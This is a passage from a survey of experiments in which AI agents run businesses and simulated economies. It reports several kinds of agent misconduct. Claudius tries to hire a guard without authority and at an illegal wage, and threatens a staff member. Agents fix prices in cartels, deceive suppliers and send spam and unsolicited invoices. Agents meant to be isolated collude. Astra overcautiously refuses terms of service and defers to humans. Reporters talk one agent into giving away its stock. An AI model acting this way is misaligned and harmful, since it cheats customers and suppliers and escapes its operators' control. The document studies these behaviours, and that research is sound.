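They expect an economy of agents to arise without anybody planning it, and to trade freely with the human economy. No single company or government could easily prevent this, because the agent economy's openness depends on many people's choices. They worry that a crash among agents could then spread to the human economy, and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. Hadfield and Koh put the temporary losses at about $1 trillion.

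Designers could limit the danger by creating a partly separate economy with its own currency. They could also build auctions that divide up resources or direct agents towards a public goal, such as scientific progress. These designs would affect which organisations agents formed. If designers made small payments easy but gave agents no way to own things jointly, agents would have to trade instead of forming firms.

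### What the agents want

Shahidi and colleagues assume that an agent works for a person or a company and gets no satisfaction from being paid. The main difficulty is then telling the agent what its employer wants. They note that selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. For the same reason, an agent should find it easier to subcontract making a standard lamp part than designing a new lamp.

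The agent's choices can also fail to serve its principal's welfare. According to economists' best-known theorem about markets, competition leads, under certain conditions, to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that the meaning of this result depends on whose welfare counts. If agents buy what their owners don't want, a market that works smoothly for the agents can still work badly for people. Ely and Szentes count only human consumption, so by their measure an economy of machines making machines is worthless, though it might have value if the machines had welfare of their own.

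Hadfield and Koh's case for large firms relies on designers giving agents goals that prevent shirking. But they also warn that we can't be sure what AI agents are optimising, and that agents may find ways to cheat that people can't detect. An owner who takes these warnings seriously has to check the firm's own agents, which raises *G*. In the last row of the earlier table, if checking added $11 per activity, the firm would switch from doing everything itself to buying everything.

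Even an agent that reliably pursues its assigned goal may be hard to organise. Human colleagues often do each other favours because they expect something back later. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served, so an agent may have no use for a bonus or a returned favour. They suggest that agents might need some form of money or record-keeping inside the firm. If agents had to pay each other for help, a firm of agents would work much more like a market.

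## Agents given a business to run, 2025 to December 2026

From 2025 on, AI companies gave language-model agents whole businesses to run, some simulated and some real. Most of the real businesses lost money. An agent with a bank account and a few free days could pay a freelancer, start subagents, ask for a loan or look for investors, and the tests give some idea of whether agents do any of this when the designers haven't already done it for them.

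### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. The instructions told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions leave the starting balance blank. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices, email suppliers and chat with customers.

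It lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid.

Claudius used a subcontractor because its instructions named one and it couldn't restock the machine itself. Andon Labs' staff would do the restocking for an hourly fee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for seven machines in the offices of several companies. Claudius came closest to making its own decision about a contractor during a quarrel. It had imagined a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Because the threat arose from an imaginary conversation, it is poor evidence that Claudius was weighing up suppliers as a business might.

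The shop's nearest equivalent to outside capital was advance orders. An employee who was a customer suggested taking them for unusual items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. If customers pay before the shop buys the goods, they finance the purchase, and nobody has to judge Claudius as an investment manager. The designers later gave Claudius payment links so that it could collect the money first.

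Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and two more agents. Seymour Cash, the new chief executive, set sales targets and decided on Claudius's financial requests. Clothius designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. It now looked much like a firm, with a manager, a division of labour and one set of accounts, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had set up that structure, and people still approved every purchase.

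The manager, Cash, may not have helped. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the full price instead of part of it. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

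Clothius was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its clearly separate role let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer also helped a great deal. Both findings fit the theories of organisation without conflict, in which copies gain by dividing up work and information. A boss who knows nothing that the worker doesn't know adds little, and can add costs that the theories leave out. For example, Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the whole night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence".

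Claudius did try to hire someone without being told to. When a staff member reported shoplifting, it asked that person to become its security officer and began to negotiate pay. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee had to tell it that it had no authority to employ anyone, which stopped the hire. Claudius seems more likely to have been imitating the shops in its training data, which have security guards, than to have calculated that a guard was worth paying for. To justify the wage, the guard would have had to prevent the theft of more than three $3 drinks an hour from one office fridge.

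Claudius and Cash also nearly made a futures contract. An engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January, and Cash planned a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides exchanging only the difference from the January price. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. A 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash dropped the plan when a colleague mentioned it. The agents were willing to take on a financial contract that someone else suggested, without checking the risk or the law.

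Customers who set out to exploit the shop could do much worse damage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test it, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Few investors would trust their savings to a manager so easily persuaded.

### One vending machine for a simulated year

Simulation makes longer tests affordable. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others deliver late or go out of business. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the test ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Under its instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts.

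By September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515, about 31 times what it started with. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. In February the leading result had been just over $8,000, according to Futurism. The research organisation Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

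The test shows that agents can now run a small trading business profitably for a long time, at least in simulation. It shows much less about how they would organise one, because the agent is given a firm to work for. Under its instructions, it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius had given its shop, and the company will provide no further help. The agent buys finished goods from its suppliers, which is trade, not subcontracting.

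The agent also has little need for investors. More money might help in the first weeks, but a single machine holds a limited amount of stock, so a second $500 could not earn another $15,000. The better models did well by finding cheap suppliers and bargaining hard, neither of which takes much capital.

### Price-fixing between agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They may cooperate and trade, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round the agents could also send each other emails and money. They knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

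Some agents fixed prices. Futurism describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the later Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the arena to propose collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

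With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. The emails provide some further evidence of a difference. Fable 5 sent about six times as many as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high.

The models appear to have proposed a cartel themselves. A cartel is an institution that several agents create together, though it is not a firm or a fund. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the July round, in which all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, telling the others that they would all sell out within a couple of days. Once they had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, which shows how fragile such arrangements are between agents with separate accounts.

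Suppose three agents each run a machine, and 300 customers a day buy from the cheapest one, splitting evenly when prices are equal. If everyone charges $2.15, each agent sells 100 bottles at a profit of $0.65, or $65 a day. An agent that charges $2.14 sells 300 bottles at a profit of $0.64 and makes $192. If the others then cut their prices until nobody makes a profit, that agent's total stays at $192. Keeping the agreement for three days would have earned it $195, so undercutting earns more only if the agreement would have ended sooner. Sol finished first in that round with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

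A merger would have solved the problem, since agents running three machines from one account would have no reason to undercut each other, but individual scoring rules this out. It also discourages lending between rivals, because a loan still unpaid at the end of the year raises the borrower's balance and lowers the lender's by the same amount. An agent should therefore lend only if something makes the borrower repay in time. The agents could have pooled their money but had good reasons not to, so the absence of a fund in the arena reflects the scoring more than the agents.

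In four arena games in September 2026, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed no cartels. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged a final balance of $10,530, compared with $14,428 when it had a location to itself. Competition reduced its final balance by 27%, so there was still a motive to collude. Differences in training probably explain why these models didn't.

All three deceived suppliers, though. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. In simulation this is an easy way to raise a balance. Real suppliers would start to demand payment in advance and check everything, which would raise the cost of using the market for honest agents too.

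### An AI boss with human staff

In 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers to look after the shop floor. This is the clearest case in these tests of an agent taking on staff, and the arrangement looks like employment in Coase's sense rather than a market deal.

But Andon Labs, not Luna, employs them and guarantees their pay, on the principle that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". It also keeps what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights of control, because it can overrule Luna. Any credit Luna obtained for the shop would likewise be a debt of Andon Labs or another legal person.

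Luna was therefore given the firm and most of the reason for hiring. A physical shop needs people to open the door and stock the shelves, so an agent running one has to find them. Luna chose the workers, and perhaps how many, but an optimiser and an imitator would both have hired somebody.

After the news site SFGate visited the shop in September 2026, Slashdot's headline described the results as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". If the shop had depended on its sales, competition might have forced Luna to stop employing people by then. Andon Labs pays to keep the shop open as an experiment, so its survival isn't evidence that an AI manager with human staff can compete.

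### Three days to make money

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, left the choice of business almost entirely open. It first gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours, with the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." According to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent gained five users but no new revenue, and ended with $250.50. It improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

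Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger test in which seven models each got $300, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each had its own computer, a bank account, an email address, web tools and an account with the payment company Stripe. They earned no money apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100.

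The agents again had difficulty finding customers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 emailed the owners of public software projects, offering to audit them, until the email services blocked it. It then realised that Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, so it sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in all, for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 set up a CV-rewriting service and advertised it by spamming people who had posted on a job-seekers' page. It later sent $81 of unsolicited invoices for the same reason as Qwen. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

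These agents gave their services names and prices, but that doesn't amount to forming a firm. The designers provided the bank and Stripe accounts that gave the agents the form of a business. The agents did choose to buy some services. Qwen, for example, subscribed to a second email provider. Qwen also persuaded a programmer to recommend its audits on X in exchange for a free one. This comes close to subcontracting, since an independent person advertised for Qwen in return for something of value, and nobody had suggested the arrangement. Qwen gave up almost nothing in the trade, as one would expect from an agent that was good at writing reports but bad at getting attention.

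On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a similar contest with fewer temptations to send spam. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each came up with five businesses and ran them for real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser and email, and ran for 77 hours without human help. Agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

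All fifteen businesses lost money. The spending figures in the table come from adding each model's revenue to its losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

The contest ranked models by profit, so Astra won despite selling nothing. Andon Labs' explanation was that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the contest, Andon Labs also thought Astra had based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Astra turned out to be right about these fifteen businesses, since an agent that spent nothing would have beaten them all. But it had hardly tried to sell anything, so being right doesn't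 make its reasoning sound.

Claude's best sellers were energy-code reports for builders, which brought in $316, and printed programmes for funerals, which brought in $338. All twelve sales in the contest came through Google advertisements. About 1.7% of people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with around 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Claude's five businesses would have brought in about $1,640 for the same spending of about $1,710, a loss of only about $70.

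Andon Labs gave every business the option of starting subagents. Faisal lists this among the tools but doesn't say whether any model used it, so MMM-Bench provides no evidence about whether agents would choose to. Even heavy use would be hard to interpret, because the published losses leave out computing costs, which made subagents free to the business.

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' test also didn't pay for their own computing. They used about $2,800 worth, or $400 each, which was more than the $300 they had to trade with. In Coase's inequality, both *M* and *G* were zero for any work a computer could do, so an agent that cared about its account balance should never have paid a freelancer for such work, however cheap the freelancer was. If agents had to pay for their own computing, some human help might have been better value.

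The agents weren't short of capital, either. The fifteen businesses in MMM-Bench started with $15,000 in total and still had about $12,260 at the end. Claude's funeral business spent the most, about $841 of its $1,000. Money from investors would only have added to the losses unless sales improved, because each dollar Claude spent brought back about 41 cents. The formula for break-even capital has no solution when the return is negative.

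### Buying computing power

Agents turn money into results more reliably in machine-learning research. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) describes FrontierML, a set of 21 research tasks that the company Induction Labs published in October 2026. For each task, an agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary computer, a few sample problems and a wallet with $10, $50 or $200 for computing and data. It decides what to buy, builds a model and submits it for testing on hidden problems.

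Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 45.4 points with $10 to spend, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. The first extra $40 therefore added 7 points, or about 0.18 per dollar, and the next $150 added 6.4, or about 0.04 per dollar. Returns per dollar stayed positive but fell sharply, as they do for the investing agent with too much money to place. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro gained only 4.1 points from having $200 instead of $10.

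Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, reports that a human researcher scored 56 with $10 and 66.1 with $200. Opus 5.5 gained more from the extra money than the researcher did, and with $200 it scored higher than the researcher did with $10.

An agent in this position might well have reason to raise outside capital. If each point were worth $10 to it, the first extra $40 would bring in $70, but the next $150 would bring in only $64, so it should stop spending at $50. If each point were worth $50, that same $150 would bring in $320, and an agent with only $50 of its own would gain by borrowing the $150. FrontierML doesn't test this, because the designers fix the budget and the agent has nobody to borrow from.

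Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the results as evidence that AI systems can "creatively sub-contract". That seems too generous, because an agent that rents a processor for an hour is making a purchase rather than subcontracting. The agent decides exactly what the processor does, and it pays even if the resulting model is useless.

FrontierML's agents can also buy output from other language models, which is closer to subcontracting. An agent that pays another model to write 10,000 training examples leaves it a good deal of freedom. But the agent pays for each word whether or not the result is satisfactory, so it carries all the risk of bad work. The rented model is more like a temporary subagent than a contractor with a reputation to protect. Induction Labs has listed marketplaces for human workers as a possible addition. If agents could choose between a processor, a model and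 a person, their choices would be much better evidence about subcontracting.

The tests at least show that agents can judge how to combine bought resources. In 28% of attempts, they trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one instead of using the simplest method. An agent needs this kind of judgement to decide whether to do work itself, but it isn't enough to manage a contractor who may hide mistakes.

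### Time, rules and training

Even if agents were quite likely to start a fund eventually, it would be unsurprising if none had done so after 77 hours. If each of fifteen agents running a business would start a fund once a year on average, and was equally likely to do so at any time, the chance that none would start one in 77 hours is about 88%. Funds would probably also come late, because a manager first needs something to show investors, so their absence in the first three days is even less informative.

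Three days is also too short a record for an investor to tell a skilled agent from an unskilled one. Suppose an agent's expected return is 5 percentage points a year above the index's, and the difference between the two typically varies by 15 percentage points from year to year. Over 77 hours, its expected advantage is about 0.04 percentage points, while luck typically moves the result by 1.4 percentage points.

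The agent has little to gain in that time anyway. If legal work for a fund cost $2,000 and the fund then earned $10,000 a year in fees, the fees would take 73 days to cover the legal work. After 77 hours they would total about $88, so an agent that expected the test to end on the fourth day would be right not to start a fund.

An agent can find a freelancer in minutes and get the work back the same day. If the agent in each business hired someone once a week on average, the chance of seeing no hires among fifteen businesses in 77 hours would be about one in a thousand. We can therefore learn a fair amount about subcontracting and subagents from short tests, but almost nothing about funds. Both calculations treat the fifteen businesses as independent, though three models ran all of them, so the calculations overstate the strength of the evidence.

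Lack of time doesn't explain everything. Most of Bottleneck Labs' agents set themselves to wait for more than half of their 72 hours, and Meta's Muse waited for more than 40 hours in a row. A person who had run out of ideas but still had $250 might have spent some of it on advice. The agents apparently didn't consider this, or didn't expect it to help.

Rules also limited the agents' options. MMM-Bench's ban on approaching strangers was meant to prevent spam, but a cautious agent might think it also covered emails to investors or possible suppliers. The 24-hour delivery rule discouraged products that depended on a slow contractor. Astra read that rule so strictly that it turned away business it could have handled. Faisal gives the example of a Santa actor who was available in time, which may mean a performer Astra could have hired.

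Training can have the same effect without any rule. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. An agent that won't accept terms can't join a freelancing platform or take out an online loan, even if it calculates that doing so would be profitable. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form, whereas Neon invented one twice. Neon, the least scrupulous of the three, was also the most independent, completing tasks that the other two sent to a person. Anthropic suspected that many of Claudius's bad deals came from its training to be helpful. These agents weren't pure profit-maximisers that had considered funds and rejected them.

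By the break-even argument, an agent with $300 or $1,000 should want outside money more than a rich one does, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on it, but only once it has found a business that earns more than it costs. The agents in Vending-Bench had found such a business but had only one machine to invest in. In the three-day tests, the agents found no profitable use for the money they already had.

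## Groups of agents in small economies, 2026

An agent running a shop alone has few other agents to hire, lend to or join. In 2026 several research groups each put many language-model agents into a shared simulated economy, where they could deal with one another. The designers usually supplied jobs or a market first, so the relevant evidence is what the agents added themselves.

### Six agents and three puzzles a day

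In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether economic relations would appear among agents that could work, make transfers and hold elections, but had no instructions about how to deal with each other. They ran 24 small worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models.

Each world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to keep running and 0.08 for each call to its language model, and it dropped out permanently when it ran out. Three cybersecurity puzzles appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Only one agent could work on each puzzle, and a program checked the answers. Agents could also send messages, give each other energy, stand for office and vote.

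Most agents were poor. In the twelve worlds of the main experiment, they made about 23 model calls a day, which cost nearly 2 units on top of the daily 3. An agent that earned nothing would last about eight days, and the average agent lasted eleven. The puzzle rewards available each day totaled 70 units, more than twice what six agents used, but the agents in each world solved only about five puzzles in total, nearly all of them the easiest kind.

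The agents in these twelve worlds made 86 transfers, worth about 135 units altogether, so the average transfer covered roughly half a day's charge. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that couldn't have paid the next charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. In two of the worlds the agents made no transfers, although they had the same tools.

Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders who chose how many public resources to provide, but they made no transfers. The researchers conclude that talk, elections and a means of payment weren't enough without productive work. One world is little evidence for this. Another problem is that the agents dropped out because they had used up a separate allowance of model calls, while they still had energy left. A gift of energy might not have kept any of them going, so the agents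 had little reason to ask for one.

Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans across all 24 worlds. The agents had no "lend" button and made loans by combining a transfer with a message about the debt, so lending was closer to something they chose than something they were given. An agent with 2 units of energy left might want a loan because it can't meet a charge of 3. Borrowing 1.5 keeps it going, and an easy puzzle would then bring in 14 units to repay the loan from. The count includes only loans where energy came back within a day, so it leaves out defaults and longer loans. Twelve of the 20 came from a single pair of GPT worlds.

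Checking messages against what happened greatly changed the counts. A search of the text alone found 169 apparent promises of access to work, but many were only requests or hypotheticals, and stricter rules left 54.

Zhang and Shang report no lasting firm, no agent that hired another for pay and no pooled investment. Their worlds offered little reason for any of these. The agents were identical, so none had a skill that another lacked. An agent with more energy could think more, but without a puzzle it had nothing useful to think about. There was no large fixed cost to share, and hardly any surplus to invest, since the agents earned only about a quarter of the energy they used.

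### An elected boss

The main experiment compared two kinds of elected leader. In six worlds the winner was an allocator, who decided which agents got the puzzles. In the other six the winner was a figurehead, and a program handed out the puzzles at random. The elections worked the same way in all twelve worlds.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. They averaged the coefficients for the puzzles each agent had received and the energy it held. This average was 0.085 higher with an allocator. The coefficient rose by 0.149 for energy but only 0.020 for puzzles. Allocators gave themselves more of the work, but they also left fewer days on which nobody got any, and the longest time an agent went without work fell by a day and a half.

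The statistical evidence for the effect on inequality is modest. Ten of the 400 ways to relabel which worlds had allocators, keeping three worlds with allocators and three without for each model, give a difference at least as large as the one observed. The *p*-value is therefore 0.025, exactly the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

An allocator resembles Coase's employer in that it directs other agents' work. But the designers created the office, and its holder neither paid the workers nor owned what they earned. The agents bargained over the office on their own initiative. In the allocator worlds, candidates made ten promises of work and kept four, and three times an agent traded its vote for a puzzle and received the puzzle. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle for its support, won, and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke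 it". Figureheads had no work to give out, and nobody in their worlds made such a promise.

Twelve more worlds each changed one feature of the allocator worlds. Removing the instruction to survive didn't save any agents and had little effect on how often they rescued each other. Agents still competed for office when neutral symbols replaced the political words. Making energy symbolic, so that agents could carry on without it, had a much larger effect. Agents made one transfer in these four worlds, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds where energy mattered.

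The agents stopped giving energy away once nobody needed it, which suggests they were calculating more than imitating. But at least 39 of the 41 transfers came from two GPT worlds, and the DeepSeek agents had made almost none to begin with, so the result mostly applies to one family of models.

The agents kept competing for puzzles even when the energy they earned was useless. The four symbolic worlds had 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work, and the increase in promises came entirely from DeepSeek. An agent working only to survive would have had no reason to compete. The agents may have treated the displayed balance as a score, or their training may have made them inclined to take on tasks whatever the reward.

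### Hiring by rule

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market in which agents had to hire each other. Its 25 agents ran on five different models, and each had one of five skills, such as data science or document work. In each round an agent received tasks from a simulated client and had to invite the others to bid on them. Each sealed bid included a price and a proposal. The winner did the work at its own expense through a temporary subagent. The buyer then inspected the result and paid between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds the program removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

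This is subcontracting in the full sense, but the rules made it compulsory. After computing costs, the value produced per completed task was 1.58 times higher in the market than in a separate test where agents had to do all their own tasks. An agent free to choose might therefore have good reason to subcontract.

Transaction costs mattered too. Bidding, choosing a winner and deciding what to pay all used computing, and a contract for a single task didn't earn enough to cover that cost. Liu and colleagues therefore put ten units of similar work in each contract.

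Nobody assigned the agents roles as buyers or contractors, but agents on some models drifted towards buying work and agents on others towards doing it. Agents also formed partnerships in which each hired the other, far more often than would be expected by chance. These partnerships lasted, but they lacked the common assets and authority of a firm.

Buyers underpaid for only 14% of adequate work, although a buyer that cared only about the current deal would always pay half. Reputation is one explanation, since bidders could see how a buyer had paid before, and buyers that paid well tended to finish richer. Models may also have learned to pay fairly in training. Instructions to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently make payment fairer.

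When Liu and colleagues told agents which model each partner ran on, trade between different models fell sharply. Agents preferred partners that ran on the same model, rather like Hanson's clans of copies, but their work did not improve and they did not get richer.

Agents are less reliable when they have to write the terms themselves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents could agree on contracts that benefited both sides when little depended on chance. In one much less predictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached such contracts, and a simple negotiating program did better. Agents also kept breaking contracts that had become easier to keep. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports poor results in a bargaining game when the two sides were in unequal positions. It also notes that an agent may never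 build the reputation that makes a promise believable if its owner can start or stop it at will. A fund would face all of these problems, because its returns are uncertain and the manager holds the money.

Agents can also work together without contracts or pay. Many of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An experiment that turns every exchange into a purchase would miss this kind of cooperation.

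### A market that selects specialists

In Economy of Minds, the system that Qi and colleagues built on the payment rule of the Hayek machine, agents pay each other but never negotiate. All of them run on the same unchanging language model and differ only in their instructions, their money and a fixed bid. The system handles a task in four steps:

1. Each agent's instructions determine whether it is eligible to act in the current situation.
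2. The eligible agent with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the program if it is the first.
4. The auction repeats until the task ends, and the last agent to act collects the reward.

Between tasks, the program sometimes charges agents rent and removes those that have run out of money. It replaces them with altered copies of the richest agents or corrected versions of failed ones. A new agent's bid is slightly higher than its competitors' bids, so it gets at least one chance to act, and the bid never changes after that.

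Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 7, and a correct answer earns 10. When the answer is right, the planner gains 3, the solver 2 and the checker 3. If only 60% of answers are right, the checker collects 6 on average but pays 7 each time, so it eventually goes bankrupt. A checker that did the same work but bid 5.5 would survive. Qi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid ends up just below what acting is worth, which is 6 here.

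No agent needs to calculate any of this, because the program sets the bids. The system is a nearly pure case of Alchian's competition.

The table gives results for four kinds of task. A lower figure is better only in the last row.

| Task | Average run | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, % correct | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research, % correct | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0, one unrestricted agent |
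| Scientific research, % correct | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 on average, another self-improving group |
| Moving data between computers, cost | 673 | 657 | 930, a program that evolves code |

On a fifth task, designing computations for a chip, the system scored 39.3 on a measure of energy and delay (again, lower is better), compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model.

The average trained group did worse on mathematics than a single agent that could write at length, although the best run was more impressive. Training raised the group's score a great deal, but it started at 15.9% because each agent could write only short answers.

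The auction also seems to explain only part of the gains. In financial research, trial and error contributed more. The average score fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without the auction, but to 33.5% when the program stopped copying successful agents and to 26.0% when it stopped trying corrected versions of failed ones.

Qi and colleagues supplied the market and the initial division of labour. The mathematics group started with planners, solvers and checkers, and each financial agent had one tool. The number of each kind of agent, the details of their instructions and the order in which they worked emerged as the system ran.

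The researchers also added a generalist agent with all the financial tools. It briefly multiplied and then fell back to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's instructions had become long and vague as they expanded to cover every job. This suggests that copies also have reason to specialise because narrow instructions can work better than broad ones.

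Like the Hayek machine's agents, these agents had no way to form a firm, but they could in theory survive as a group. Payments between members cancel out, and Qi and colleagues note that bankruptcy can't remove a cartel that makes money from outsiders.

### Betting with different information

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published economic predictions and their pass marks before testing the predictions on Claude Opus 4.8. This makes it harder to pick out only the results that look good.

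In one market, three agents bet on the state of a simulated world, and the winners shared the pool in proportion to their winning bets. All three received the same clue, but it was always right for one agent, wrong 10% of the time for another and wrong 25% of the time for the third. In theory, the best-informed agent's wealth should grow about 38% faster per round than its nearest rival's, which compounds to a factor of more than 400,000 over 40 rounds. The best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

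The other two would have done better to give the best-informed agent their money at the start in return for a share of its winnings. But that agent had no reason to offer this, since it was going to win their money anyway. A skilled agent needs investors when it can bet against people other than those investors. In a closed group, one agent can end up managing all the money without anyone setting up a fund.

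Qian also measured what agents could gain by combining information. Suppose one agent sees a coin toss and another learns only whether the coin matches the correct answer. Neither clue is useful alone, but together they give the answer. When Qian showed both clues to one copy of Opus, it captured about 90% of the possible gain. That is a strong reason for two agents to work together, but Qian combined the clues for them, so the test doesn't show whether agents would share their clues on their own.

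The prediction that two copies, agents with the same model and the same clue, would stay equally rich failed. They did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. In the other two, one copy happened to make a different bet, lost heavily and never caught up. Luck can therefore make one copy richer than another when they have separate accounts.

In a second experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position paid a bonus that stood for human control, and a competing reward was highest at another. Qian wanted to see whether agents moved gradually as the payments changed, but they bunched together in all 72 runs, so the planned test was inconclusive. When the two options were fairly similar in attractiveness, chance could determine where a group settled. Under one set of payments, seven groups settled at or near the peak of the competing reward and one settled almost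 exactly on the bonus. Similarly, an organisation that appears in a single run may be only one of several that the same incentives could produce.

### A town that left its prices alone

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated version of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 weeks. The town started with 762 businesses. Agents could work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages.

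The agents made little use of these powers. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busiest tourist conditions as in the quietest, but wages were only 3% higher and owners changed about 0.3% of prices. In a typical run, agents changed a price about 18 times in 28,000 actions. An owner trying to maximise profit would have tested a higher price when demand rose. The agents also saved almost everything they received. Twenty of them got a gift of 5,000 rupees and still had about 97% of it 13 days later, whereas human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of such a windfall.

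The town's agents ran on fairly small models, and the best vending-machine agents attend closely to prices and even collude to fix them. Still, the town is a reason not to assume that an agent with money is an optimiser. If agents don't change a price when they have a tool for it, their failure to found companies is weak evidence about whether companies would be profitable.

The town also made companies hard to form. Regmi and colleagues name no action for founding a business, lending or investing. Agents could hardly have discussed starting a business together, because a limit on simultaneous conversations blocked about 97% of invitations to talk, and all 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation failed.

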